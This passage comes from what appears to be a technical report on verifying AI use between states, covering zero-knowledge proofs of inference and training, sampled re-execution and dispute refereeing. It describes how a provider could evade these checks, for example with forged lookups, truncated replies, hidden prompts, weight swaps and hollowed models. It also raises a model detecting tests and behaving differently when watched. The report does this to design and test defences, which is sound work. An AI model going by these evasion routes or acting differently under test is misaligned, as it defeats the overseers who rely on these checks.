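The check runs backwards through the model, from the reply to the prompt. At each layer, it turns a claim about the layer's output into one claim about its input and another about its weights. State B knows the prompt, so it can check the claim about the first layer's input itself, and it checks the claims about the weights against the commitment. The prover can cover all the tokens of a reply in a single pass because the reply already exists.

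### Looking up the remaining steps

Some steps in a model cannot easily be written as a few additions and multiplications. One example is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe the usual solution, which is to calculate a table of inputs and outputs in advance and prove that each step matches one of its rows. A prover that claims ReLU turns −2 into 2 will fail, because the table has no such row. Sable also uses table lookups to enforce its limits, such as the requirement that the remainder be between 0 and 7.

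Checking every lookup separately would take too long, so Sable compares two sums of fractions. Suppose the prover looks up 2, 2 and 5. Each lookup adds a fraction, giving 1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 5). The prover also states how often it used each row of the table, which gives 2/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 5). The two sums are equal, and the verifier confirms this at a random value of Z. If the prover had used a value that is not in the table, such as 4, the first sum would contain 1/(Z − 4), which the second sum could not match.

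Without a safeguard, a prover could cheat this method by repeating the same false lookup exactly p times. In arithmetic that wraps around at p, the copies add up to p/(Z − 4), which equals zero, so they don't change the sum. A text of 16,384 tokens needs about 700 billion lookups, more than 300 times p, so a prover could include that many false ones. Sable prevents this by splitting the lookups into groups of about a billion, which is fewer than p.

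### Hiding the weights

The techniques described so far can make a proof sound without keeping the model secret. Sable as built is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates how quickly its proofs would reveal a private model's weights. For each column of weights, a proof reveals the polynomial's values at 153 random places, with four values at each. Anyone who collects half of all the values, which takes about 19,000 proofs, can work out the weights with ordinary algebra. If State A proved each of its 1,000 test answers separately, State B could reconstruct the model after about 19 rounds of testing. Solberg therefore recommends the system only for models whose weights are already public.

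Random masks can prevent this. Suppose a weight is 5. State A picks a random number, 3, commits to the line 5 + 3x, and never opens it at x = 0. If State B asks for the value at x = 1, it sees 8, which is equally consistent with every possible weight because the 3 was random. But if State B also sees the value at x = 2, which is 11, it can use the two points to calculate the line's value at x = 0, which is the weight. A mask with more random terms can hide the weight through more openings, but only up to a limit.

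FlashProve hides the weights, but its commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of requests. After that, State A would have to make a new commitment and prove that it covers the same weights. Otherwise, it could swap models when it changes commitments. The system also has to mask the numbers exchanged during the checks. In the sumcheck example, the prover's polynomial equals 18 at k = 0, which reveals the product of two matrix entries.

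### Replacing the verifier's questions with a hash

With the Fiat–Shamir method, State B no longer has to send the prover random numbers. Instead, the prover hashes everything it has sent up to that point and uses the result as the next random number, r. It cannot choose r first and then find a false C that passes, because changing C also changes r.

The proof is then a file that anyone can check at any time, so a third country can verify State A's claim without relying on State B. A dishonest verifier also can no longer learn secrets by sending badly made questions. But the prover can now try many false proofs in private and publish only one that works. In Sable, each attempt to get a favorable random number succeeds with a probability of at most 2^−103. A prover that made 2^80 attempts, about a trillion trillion, would have at most about one chance in eight million of succeeding. This calculation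 assumes that the hash function's output is as unpredictable as truly random numbers, which nobody can prove about a real hash function.

### What State B still has to trust

Some proof systems need a secret set-up. Somebody draws random numbers, uses them to calculate public parameters for making and checking proofs, and then destroys the numbers. Anyone who keeps them can forge proofs. Several parties can share the job in a ceremony, each adding its own secret, and the set-up is safe if at least one of them destroys its part. If State B takes part, it needs to trust only itself for the set-up. A third country would have to trust that State A and State B had not both kept their secrets. Scaramuzza and colleagues list a "transparent" set-up, which involves no such secret, among their criteria for choosing a proof system. Sable and FlashProve both rely on hash functions and need no secret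 set-up.

State B also needs a correct program for checking proofs. A program that omits one equation or one limit will still accept every honest proof, so normal use won't reveal the mistake. But a dishonest prover that finds it can get false statements accepted. Testing can easily miss such mistakes too. For example, a program that doesn't split the lookups would pass any test on a model small enough to need fewer than p of them. FlashProve uses Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs step by step, to confirm that its protocol is sound and keeps secrets. It tests the programs that carry out the protocol but does not prove them correct.

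State A relies on the program that produces the proof, and State B relies on the program that checks it. A fault in the proving program might leak State A's weights, but it cannot make a false claim pass State B's check. Each state can therefore write its own program, as long as both work from the same specification.

Choosing what to prove takes as much care as the mathematics. FlashProve does not check whether a reply is complete, so a reply that has been cut short passes as a complete one. If a model begins with a harmless introduction and goes on to give dangerous instructions, State A could submit only the introduction. Sable's proofs include the rule for when a reply ends, which prevents this.

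Models often pick the next token at random from the likely ones, so State A could also generate 20 replies and submit the safest. Sable bases these picks on a random number that the verifier supplies. State A could still refuse to answer until it receives a number that produces a safe reply. Solberg suggests counting the refusals, and the states could go further and treat every missing answer as a dangerous one.

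State A could also put a hidden instruction to be cautious in front of each question. The proof would be correct, but for a different prompt from the one State B intended, so State B has to see the full input. A model that detects the test without such an instruction is more worrying. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which cars ran differently during emissions tests. A zero-knowledge proof would not have exposed the cheating, because it would only have confirmed that the cars' software ran as written.

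Anyone can download an open model and calculate its commitment, but for a secret model State B has only the commitment that State A provides. Solberg warns that the verifier must never get this commitment from the prover, nor the tables and other constants that the proof uses, since a prover that chooses the tables can change what the model calculates. His soundness result also assumes that every committed weight is between −127 and 127. For a secret model, confirming this would require an extra proof each time the developer released a new version. Even a perfect proof cannot show that the committed weights are the ones running on the chips in D, which requires evidence from the machines.

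### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

These proofs also depend on mathematical problems being hard, and nobody has proved that they are. Cryptographers trust a problem because many people have tried to solve it and failed. In 2026, AI models began to weaken that kind of evidence. Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how researchers used the company's model Claude Mythos Preview to attack HAWK, a proposed digital signature method that had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic, the model found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys after 60 hours of work. No system in use was affected.

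On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which relies on problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Governments are adopting two lattice-based standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, because they expect quantum computers to break older methods. One paper describes a quantum algorithm that attacks the mathematics behind both standards, but it beats existing attacks only for keys far larger than anyone uses. Independent reviewers told NPR that the algorithm would require a quantum computer with many more atoms than the observable universe contains (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

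In its statement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), Anthropic still called the two standards among the strongest available. But it had less long-term confidence in "structured" lattices, whose extra regularity makes the standards efficient, than in unstructured ones. A group of outside cryptographers expects others to improve the attack soon, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. Sable and FlashProve do not use lattices, so the result does not affect them directly.

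On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director issued a separate warning that AI companies had told the government of new findings that affect the security of some current cryptography. They added that the findings posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant methods. Matishak and Martin (*Feds*, 2026) note that the NSA's guidance does not describe any algorithm as broken and leaves the lattice standards unchanged.

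A US official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery from the one in Anthropic's papers but would not name the companies involved, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The best evidence suggests the discovery concerns elliptic curves, which protect most secure web connections. HeadTopics' *NSA warns AI discoveries threaten encryption, urges shift to post-quantum cryptography* relays an NBC News report, based on one unnamed source, that OpenAI and Anthropic had found weaknesses in two widely used curves, P-256 and Curve25519, but not in RSA, an older method. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, read the NSA's guidance and also concluded that curves of this size were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought.

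Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, gave a different account. He said he had received a briefing and told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called Prince's remarks grossly irresponsible, according to Sky News Arabia's *اكتشافات غامضة تثير القلق*. But Cloudflare has acted on what it heard, and WSVN's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems* reports that it moved its own deadline for the change from 2029 to 2027.

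The government and the companies have not published the discoveries, so outsiders do not know for certain which methods are weaker, by how much, or whether an attacker could exploit the weakness with ordinary computers. They also cannot tell whether the weakness extends to the curves used in zero-knowledge proofs. Some proof systems, including zkLLM, an earlier one for language models, use a special type of elliptic curve, different from the two that NBC named.

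If someone broke those curves, the main danger would be forgery. A prover could commit to one set of weights and later open the commitment as another. In many elliptic-curve proof systems, secrecy does not depend on the hard problem, so an old proof would still not reveal State A's weights. Encrypted messages are more exposed, because spies can store them now and read them after a breakthrough. A forger also could not change a proof that State B had already received and dated, but State B could no longer trust a proof that first appeared after the break.

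Proofs built on hash functions avoid this problem but are usually larger. A large quantum computer would break elliptic curves but is expected to weaken good hash functions much less, and none of the results made public in 2026 breaks a hash function that these proof systems use. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that the Ethereum researcher Justin Drake argued that Anthropic's papers vindicated Bitcoin's and Ethereum's plans to rely on hashes alone. Relying on hashes is reasonable on present evidence, but hash functions are also secure only because nobody has found a good attack.

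AI verification calls for extra caution because the prover may be the party best able to find such an attack. If an unreleased model in D discovered a way to forge proofs, State A could keep the method secret and go on sending State B proofs that passed every check. The outside cryptographers who assessed the lattice attack recommend combining methods based on different mathematics. State B could likewise demand two proofs of each claim, one based on hash functions and one on another hard problem, so that State A would have to break both to cheat. Producing both proofs would take more computing time and increase the risk of a leak, since a flaw in either system's masks could expose State A's weights.

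## What cryptographic proofs cost at frontier scale

State A could already feasibly prove its 1,000 test answers if its model were like Llama 4 Maverick, the 400-billion-parameter model that FlashProve handles. Proving a trillion tokens of replies a day would take about twice as many chips as data centre D has, and nobody has yet proved a large training run.

### Measured costs

In 2024, a system called zkLLM took about 13 minutes to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model. Sable and FlashProve, both from November 2026, handle larger models in less time. Solberg measured Sable on a single GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models) and compared its timings with published ones for the other two. FlashProve's checking time comes from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

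| System | Model | GPU | Tokens | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Hides weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | A100 | 2,048 | 803 s | Short | – | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | 19 s on one core | No |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | RTX PRO 6000 | 16,384 | 398 s | 346 MiB | 40 s on one core | No |
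| Sable | Qwen3, 30 billion (3.3 billion per token) | RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 | 85 s | 106 MiB | 20 s on one core | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion (16 billion per token) | H100 | 24 requests of 1,024 | 223 s | 18.8 MB per request | 21 s per request on one thread | Yes |

The smaller figures in brackets are for mixtures of experts, models that use only some of their weights for each token. FlashProve processes the weights one layer at a time, so the whole model does not have to fit on the GPU, but the machine needs about 290 GB of ordinary memory. FlashProve also takes 39 minutes to commit to the weights before the first proof.

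These rows cannot be ranked by speed, because the proofs establish different things. Most of FlashProve's 1,024 tokens are context. By default, each proof checks only one token, the one the model ranks highest after everything before it. If State A proved a 500-token answer this way, the proof would check only the last token. An optional setting checks every token of the reply, and Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that Anthropic's researchers found no measurable loss of speed when they used it. But Solberg notes that this setting also accepts tokens the model did not rank first, which could leave State A some freedom over the wording. Sable covers every generated token, and Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, also set out to prove a model's output from end to end.

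Sable's times do not include hiding the weights, which State A would need to do. Its GPU also has 3.5 times as many processing cores as the A100 that zkLLM used. Dividing each time by the number of tokens and the number of parameters used per token removes some of the other differences. By that measure, zkLLM takes 30 trillionths of a second, FlashProve takes 0.56, and Sable takes between 0.48 and 0.75 on its 32-billion-parameter model. Sable is much slower on the mixture-of-experts model, at 3.4 to 6.3, partly because it must commit to all 30 billion weights even though each token uses only a tenth of them.

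The most useful number for planning is the proof multiple, the time to prove a piece of work divided by the time to do it. Sable's is 41 to 50 against Solberg's own software for running the model, but about 90 against a faster standard system. FlashProve's is about 72, rising to 94 under the heaviest load tested. FlashProve's figures compare proving with reading a prompt, which a GPU does quickly because it processes all the tokens at once. Writing a reply takes longer per token but proving it doesn't, so long replies lower the multiple.

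By Solberg's figures, a GPU running the standard system takes about 45 seconds to answer a batch of 32 requests, each with a 4,096-token prompt and a 512-token reply. Sable would need roughly 2,300 seconds to prove the same batch, about 50 times as long. For a single such request, the GPU would take about 21 seconds and the proof about 105, only 5 times as long. But a busy service batches its requests, so 50 to 90 times is a more realistic range.

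### From test answers to a whole service

Time and money are hardly obstacles to proving a short question-and-answer test. FlashProve could prove 1,000 answers, each with 1,024 tokens of context, in about 2.6 hours on one H100. Sable would take 26 hours for 1,000 answers of 4,096 tokens, which would cost $64 at Solberg's price of 6.4 cents each. Tests of agents are harder to prove because an agent working on a long coding task needs far more context than the 1,024 tokens FlashProve can handle.

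Proving all the replies of a public service is a much larger job. FlashProve gets through about 111 tokens a second on one H100, so a billion tokens would take

10^9 / (111 × 3,600) ≈ 2,500 H100-hours.

A service that handled a trillion tokens a day would keep

10^12 / (111 × 86,400) ≈ 104,000 H100s

busy with proofs alone. At $2.50 an hour, the price Solberg uses for his GPU, that would cost about $6.2 million a day. Proving one token in a thousand would occupy about 104 H100s.

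Receiving and checking the proofs would also be a lot of work for State B. A trillion tokens make up almost a billion requests of 1,024 tokens, so State B would receive about 18 petabytes of proofs a day and need some 240,000 processor threads to check them. If it held the weights, it could instead rerun each prompt in about an eighth of a second on an H100. A FlashProve proof of a short request therefore saves State B little computing time, and its main advantage is that State A can keep its weights secret.

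FlashProve also limits how many requests each commitment can cover. The limit of about 16 million seems generous for a small service, but this service would reach it every 24 minutes. Since a new commitment takes 39 minutes to make, State A would need at least two machines dedicated to making them.

All the proving figures would be higher for models that use more parameters per token. If a model used 160 billion, ten times as many as Llama 4 Maverick, and proving time rose in proportion, proving a trillion tokens a day would take about a million H100s, and proving one in a thousand of those tokens would take about 1,040. Running the model would also take more compute, so the proof multiple might stay about the same. These are rough estimates, because Sable's results on the mixture of experts show that proving time is not always proportional to the number of active parameters.

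Longer texts also take more proving time per token. A model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so this work grows with the square of the text's length. Sable takes 57 percent longer to prove one text of 16,384 tokens than four of 4,096. At 16,384 tokens, the comparisons are about half the work. If the other work per token stayed the same, a text eight times as long would take about 4.5 times as much proving time per token. This estimate cannot yet be tested with Sable, because a 32,000-token text does not fit in its GPU's 96 GB of memory.

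State A could prove only some of its replies, with State B choosing them after State A has committed to all of them. A simple formula gives the added cost:

extra cost = share proved × proof multiple.

If proving a reply costs 50 times as much as generating it, proving 0.1 percent of replies would add 5 percent to the cost of running the service, or 9 percent if the multiple is 90.

But the formula leaves out the extra GPU time needed to serve an integer model, which may exceed the time needed for proofs. Both systems prove integer models, and ordinary replies rarely match what those models would produce. Ticong reports that FlashProve's developers examined 192 replies from the usual floating-point version and found none that followed the integer model's first choice at every token. State A does not know in advance which replies State B will pick, so it would have to serve the integer version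 to everyone. In Solberg's tests under heavy load, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B produced 213 tokens a second, compared with 366 for a standard 8-bit version. At those speeds, every reply would take about 72 percent more GPU time, far more than the 5 percent for proofs. Better software could narrow this gap, since Solberg's engine handles prompts in smaller groups and uses older code for some of its multiplications.

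*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid this problem by leaving the service's software as it is. It records the floating-point computation, then proves that randomly chosen pieces are correct to within normal rounding. In tests on a 4-billion-parameter model, the recording reduced the service's speed by 1 to 13 percent. However, the default settings would let a provider skip just under half of the computation on every reply without being caught, and stricter settings need more samples. Even for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, making the proof took about 103 times as long as producing the reply, so Song suggests proving at most 1 percent of replies, which would roughly double the cost of the service.

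Checking only part of a computation isn't enough to make a proof fast. Song describes another system, SLP, that took 1,259 seconds to prove 5 of the 163 blocks of a 70-billion-parameter model, and SLP did not hide the weights.

Even proofs of every reply would not account for D's computing power. In the Hollow-LLM attack, which Song also describes, a provider fills a large model with zeros or simple patterns, so that running it takes much less computation than its published design would require. The proofs would all be valid, but State B would overestimate how busy D's chips had been if it relied on them, and the spare chips could train something else.

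### Proofs of training

Running a model takes only a forward pass, in which data goes through the layers to produce an output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change each weight, and an optimiser, which makes the changes. A large training run repeats these steps perhaps a million times or more on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. A proof of the whole run would have to cover every step and every exchange.

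Earlier proofs of training covered much smaller jobs. Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove each training step on VGG-11, an image-recognition network. VeriLoRA took about 250 seconds per step for a 13-billion-parameter language model, but only for a form of fine-tuning that changes a small set of added weights. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that proving a training run would multiply the computation it requires by about 500,000. At that rate, D would need almost 80,000 years to prove a 58-day run. If researchers cut the multiple to 50, the proof would still occupy all of D's chips for about eight years.

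*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) avoids most of this work by proving the finished model's score on a set of test texts instead. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the texts, so the developer cannot train the model to do well on them. For texts of 512 tokens, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times cover only the main operations, not a complete proof. The auditor could check the results in under half a second.

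This would help State B confirm that a committed model passed the agreed test. But the proof does not cover the backward pass, the optimiser or the training data, so it would be the same whether State A had used 10^24 or 10^27 operations to train the model. It therefore cannot support State A's claim that no training run exceeded 10^26 operations.

In a June 2026 proposal, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang describe a way to verify the training run itself. The developer would commit to its data, starting weights and training procedure in advance. During training, its chips would hash selected results at every step, and an auditor's device would record the traffic between servers. The auditor would later pick some steps at random. For each one, the developer would reload the stored weights, run the step again and prove that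 a random selection of the numbers matched both the hashes and the recorded traffic. The proof would cover the chips' actual floating-point arithmetic, so the developer would not have to train an integer version.

For a model with 405 billion parameters and a $100 million training budget, they estimate that this would add 2 to 10 percent to the developer's costs. Most of that comes from making the chips round numbers the same way every time, because otherwise the repeated step would not match the original. Consistent rounding slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6 to 8.2 percent. Hashing would add an estimated 0.5 to 1.5 percent. Storage is manageable, since one copy of the weights takes up 810 GB and keeping the last 100 steps takes 81 TB.

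The estimate of 2 to 10 percent can't be compared directly with the multiple of 500,000, because it leaves out the computation needed to make the proofs and the plan proves only samples. At that multiple, sampling whole steps would still take too much computation. Proving just one step of a million-step run would take half as much as the entire run. The plan therefore depends on checking only some of the numbers within each step, and nobody has yet measured how much computation that takes for a large model.

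It also leaves out much of how developers train current models, including mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning (training by reward, which developers use after the initial training) and runs split among several data centres. The auditor's device also cannot monitor traffic between chips in the same server. For one common way of dividing a model among such chips, existing settings that make results repeatable reduce the speed of communication by 64 to 89 percent. Peigné-Lefebvre and his colleagues list 13 open problems and think a working proof of concept would take about three years.

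### How much further costs could fall

Proofs of running a model have become much faster to produce in two years. FlashProve is about 54 times faster than zkLLM per active parameter and token while still hiding the weights, although some of the gain comes from a newer GPU. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of Llama 4 Maverick, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve averages about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described such proofs as thousands of times slower than running the model, but it cited zkLLM's 2024 results.

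A company called Attestable announced a speed of 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*. Allowing for model size, that is within about 10 percent of FlashProve's rate. But by mid-August Attestable had not published its proof system or anything that would let outsiders repeat the test, so its claim adds little evidence.

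Some of the remaining problems need only more engineering. Using several GPUs would allow longer texts. Developers could also shrink Sable's proofs by proving that a verifier accepted the original proof and sending State B only this second, smaller proof. Solberg has built part of such a system and estimates that its hashing would add about 6 percent to the proving time for 4,096 tokens. Enter.co's *FlashProve* reports that Anthropic credits its model Claude with FlashProve's improvements, so AI may speed up this kind of work.

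Solberg's model of how long the same work should take on his GPU suggests that faster code could make Sable run about 1.6 to 2.5 times faster. Larger speedups, such as another fiftyfold one, would probably need new mathematics or specialised chips. Some accuracy improvements would also make proofs slower. About a third of Sable's accuracy loss comes from certain 8-bit numbers. Solberg estimates that using 12 bits for them would increase proving time by 30 percent for 4,096 tokens and 68 percent for 16,384.

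More secrecy could also have drawbacks. FlashProve hides a model's weights but not its architecture (the arrangement of its layers), which State A may also want to protect. Anthropic warns that how long a proof takes to produce might reveal something about the weights. State A could prevent this by sending every proof after the same fixed delay, but State B would then wait longer for its answer.

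Proving everything will always take extra computation, however much it is optimised, because the prover has to do the original computation and then produce evidence for it. If the multiple fell tenfold, from today's 50–90 to 5–9, State A would still need five to nine chips making proofs for every chip answering requests.

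## Re-running a sample of the work instead of proving all of it

State A could avoid most of the expense of proofs by keeping records of its work and letting someone re-run a few randomly chosen pieces. Re-running a piece takes roughly as much computing as the original work. Checking a model's reply takes less, because a model reads text faster than it writes it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that checking is three to five times faster. Re-running 0.1 percent of replies would therefore add at most about 0.1 percent to the cost of a service, whereas proving the same replies would add 5 percent or more.

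### Commit, challenge, compare

State A divides the quarter's work into segments, such as single training steps or batches of replies. For each segment it stores the inputs, the program, the random numbers used and the result, and it sends State B a commitment to all of them. After receiving the commitments, State B picks some segments at random. State A opens the records for those segments, and someone runs them again and compares the results. State B has to count a lost record as a failure, because otherwise State A could claim to have lost every false record that State B picked.

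If a share v of the segments is false and State B checks k of them, its chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − v)^k.

If 1 percent of segments are false, checking 300 at random gives about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. That chance hardly depends on the total number of segments, so 300 checks work as well for a billion training steps as for a million. For a million steps, the checks would repeat only 0.03 percent of the work.

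Large violations are easy to find this way. A training run of 10^26 operations would use about 64 percent of data centre D's quarterly capacity. If State A hid the run behind invented records of other work, and all segments were the same size, checking three segments would have a 95 percent chance of finding a false record. Small changes are much harder to find. Suppose a model gave three dangerous answers to 1,000 test questions and State A changed all three. Re-running 300 of the answers would miss every change about a third of the time (0.7^3), so State B should re-run the whole test.

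The formula holds only if State A cannot predict which segments State B will choose. If State B picked them before the commitment, State A could do those segments honestly and invent the rest. Each segment must also be checkable by itself, and the draws must be independent. The records must also cover everything that D did, and re-running segments cannot establish that they do.

### Why honest re-runs disagree

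An honest re-run can differ from the original because rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions, and different types of chip divide up the sum differently. In a mixture-of-experts model, the other requests in a batch can also affect which experts process a token. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters was given the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different replies, even though it always took its top-ranked token. Comparing hashes would treat all these differences as cheating, because even the smallest change to a file changes its whole hash.

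One solution is to make the software deterministic, so that every honest run gives identical bits. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, built a library called RepOps for this purpose. When a chip multiplies two matrices, it can calculate the entries of the result in any order, but RepOps makes it add up the products within each entry in a fixed order. Because this leaves some of the chip's parallel capacity unused, the work takes longer:

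| Model | GPU | Extra time to run | Extra time to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | T4 (16 GB) | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion | A100 (40 GB) | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion | A100 (80 GB) | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

Peigné-Lefebvre and his colleagues measured a much smaller slowdown, but they used only one type of chip, while RepOps makes different types produce the same results. State A would therefore probably face a smaller slowdown if the re-executor used the same chips as D. RepOps also works only on single GPUs and at 32-bit precision, so it could not yet handle a frontier training run.

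A re-executor with fewer chips than D would face this problem too. If a 58-day run has a million steps, each step takes D's 50,000 chips about five seconds. A facility with 500 chips would need about 500 seconds per step, or 42 hours for 300 steps, which is manageable. But it would have to divide each step among its chips differently, which would change the sums unless the software fixed the order of additions across the whole cluster.

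### How much difference to accept

The alternative is to allow small differences between the results, up to a set limit. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) does this with the numbers inside a model's last layer. For every 32 tokens of a reply, the provider records the 128 largest numbers and their positions, compressed into 258 bytes. The largest numbers are used because rounding disturbs small ones more. The verifier runs the finished reply through the model and compares its own numbers with the recorded ones. A chip stores each number as some digits and a power of two, much like scientific notation. A reply fails if more than 38 of the 128 powers differ or if the digits differ too much.

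Ong and colleagues generated replies to 400 prompts on three models, varying the GPUs, the way the work was split, and the software for attention, the part of a model that compares tokens with each other. In honest runs, at most 28 powers differed. When they secretly added instructions to the prompt, at least 67 differed, even if the addition only told the model to praise tacos. When they used a different model, at least 125 differed. The test therefore raised no false alarms and missed none of these changes. However, they chose its limits after seeing how much the honest runs varied, so the lack of false alarms is weaker evidence than it seems.

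*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a real training project that used TOPLOC and relied on strangers' computers to generate text for reinforcement learning. The project rewarded providers for valid batches and penalized them for invalid ones, and providers could not tell which batches it would check.

TOPLOC is worse at detecting smaller changes to a model. It can barely distinguish a model running at 8-bit precision from the same model at 16 bits, and slight fine-tuning is also hard to detect. A provider can also generate the reply with a cheap model and then run the finished text once through the expensive one to get valid numbers. Those numbers would show only that the expensive model had processed the reply, not that it had generated it.

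Karvonen and colleagues address this by also checking how the provider picked each token. Many systems give every possible token a score ℓ, add a random number g multiplied by a "temperature" T, and choose the token with the highest total. If the verifier knows the seed that generated the random numbers, it can repeat the choice. When its own choice v differs from the provider's token p, it calculates the gap

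δ = (ℓ_v + T·g_v) − (ℓ_p + T·g_p).

Rounding probably explains the difference between totals of 7.31 and 7.30, but probably not between 7.31 and 4.10. More than 98 percent of tokens match exactly in honest runs, so the verifier averages the gaps over many tokens. The only extra record this test, Token-DiFR, needs is the seed.

The researchers tried it on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens for each set-up. They measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Token-DiFR scored above 0.999 within 300 tokens when the provider had compressed the model's weights to 4 bits. When the provider had compressed only the model's stored intermediate results to 8 bits, detection typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A second test, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed fingerprints of the model's internal numbers and detected the 4-bit weights with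 two tokens. Like TOPLOC, it cannot show how the provider chose the tokens.

Token-DiFR did worse when the honest runs came from several types of chip. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the standard average could no longer detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, though other ways of combining the gaps could. Honest runs using one popular software package also produced differences about as large as those from 8-bit compression, so Karvonen and colleagues left the package out of their main definition of honest behaviour. State A and State B would have to negotiate such exclusions, and State A could make cheating easier to hide by insisting on a wide range of chips and software.

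### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

If a re-run doesn't match State A's records, State A can blame the re-executor. Refereed delegation settles such disputes with very little computing. Two parties run the same program, and if they report different results, a referee finds the first point where the two runs diverged. Arun and colleagues adapted the method to AI training in a system called Verde.

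Each party saves copies of the model at intervals during training and sends the referee a hash of each copy. The referee finds the first hash that differs, which narrows the dispute to one interval. Both parties rerun that interval, saving copies more often, and repeat the process until they have narrowed the dispute to a single training step. With 100 copies per round, three rounds are enough for a run of a million steps, and each party reruns only about 1 percent of the training.

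The referee then breaks the step into operations, such as individual matrix multiplications, and compares hashes of their inputs and outputs. There must be an operation where the parties agree on the inputs but not on the output. The referee performs that operation and sees who was wrong. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

Verde accepts the right result if at least one party is honest, but it needs deterministic software, since otherwise two honest parties could disagree. If both parties lie in the same way, nobody raises a dispute and the false result stands. Two companies that answer to State A's government would therefore give State B little assurance. Running everything twice also doubles the computing required, and for D's largest training runs it would take a second data centre of the same size. Re-running only a sample, and calling in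 the referee when the results differ, would take less computing. The referee might then need to see only tens of megabytes of State A's data.

### Checking how a model was trained

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposed using such records to enforce international rules on training. Chips would occasionally save fingerprints of the weights in their memory, and developers would keep enough information to show inspectors how training had produced those weights. Governments would also track the supply of chips so that nobody could build up a large hidden stock. The detection formula for segments also applies to chips. If a forbidden run used 10 percent of a state's chips and left fingerprints on all of them, a random sample of 29 chips would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them.

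Random sampling can easily miss a single false step in training. State A could train one model for 500,000 steps, swap in the weights of another, and record the swap as an ordinary step. Only one step in a million would be false, so 300 random checks would find it 0.03 percent of the time. Proof-of-Learning (2021) instead re-runs the steps that changed the weights most, because an honest step usually changes them only a little. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud's later Proof-of-Training-Data tests whether each saved copy of the model has partly memorised the data that the developer claims to have just used. Both methods need much less computation than full proofs, but Arun and colleagues point out that neither has a rigorous guarantee and that researchers have demonstrated many practical attacks. They think such methods may suit only low-value tasks.

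Storage also limits what State B can check. To repeat a step, the re-executor needs the weights from just before it. If State A kept only the last 100 copies, as Peigné-Lefebvre and his colleagues suggest, and each step took five seconds, State B would have to challenge a step within about eight minutes. If State A saved one copy every 1,000 steps, a million-step run would have only 1,000 segments, and checking 300 of them would repeat 30 percent of the training.

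### Opening one path through the network

A method from March 2026 avoids re-running even a whole segment. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the prover commits to the model's weights and to the value of every neuron (a single unit of the network) while it produces a reply. The verifier picks a random neuron in the last layer. The prover opens the commitments to that neuron's value, the values of all the neurons that feed into it, and the weights on those connections, and the verifier checks the arithmetic. The verifier then picks one of the feeding neurons at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, back to the input.

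Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking single neurons at random. But in their experiments, when a prover used the wrong model, discrepancies typically appeared only in the later layers, so many single-neuron checks would pass. They instead check a complete path connecting the reply to the prompt. Producing a proof for such a path takes milliseconds, compared with minutes for older full proofs.

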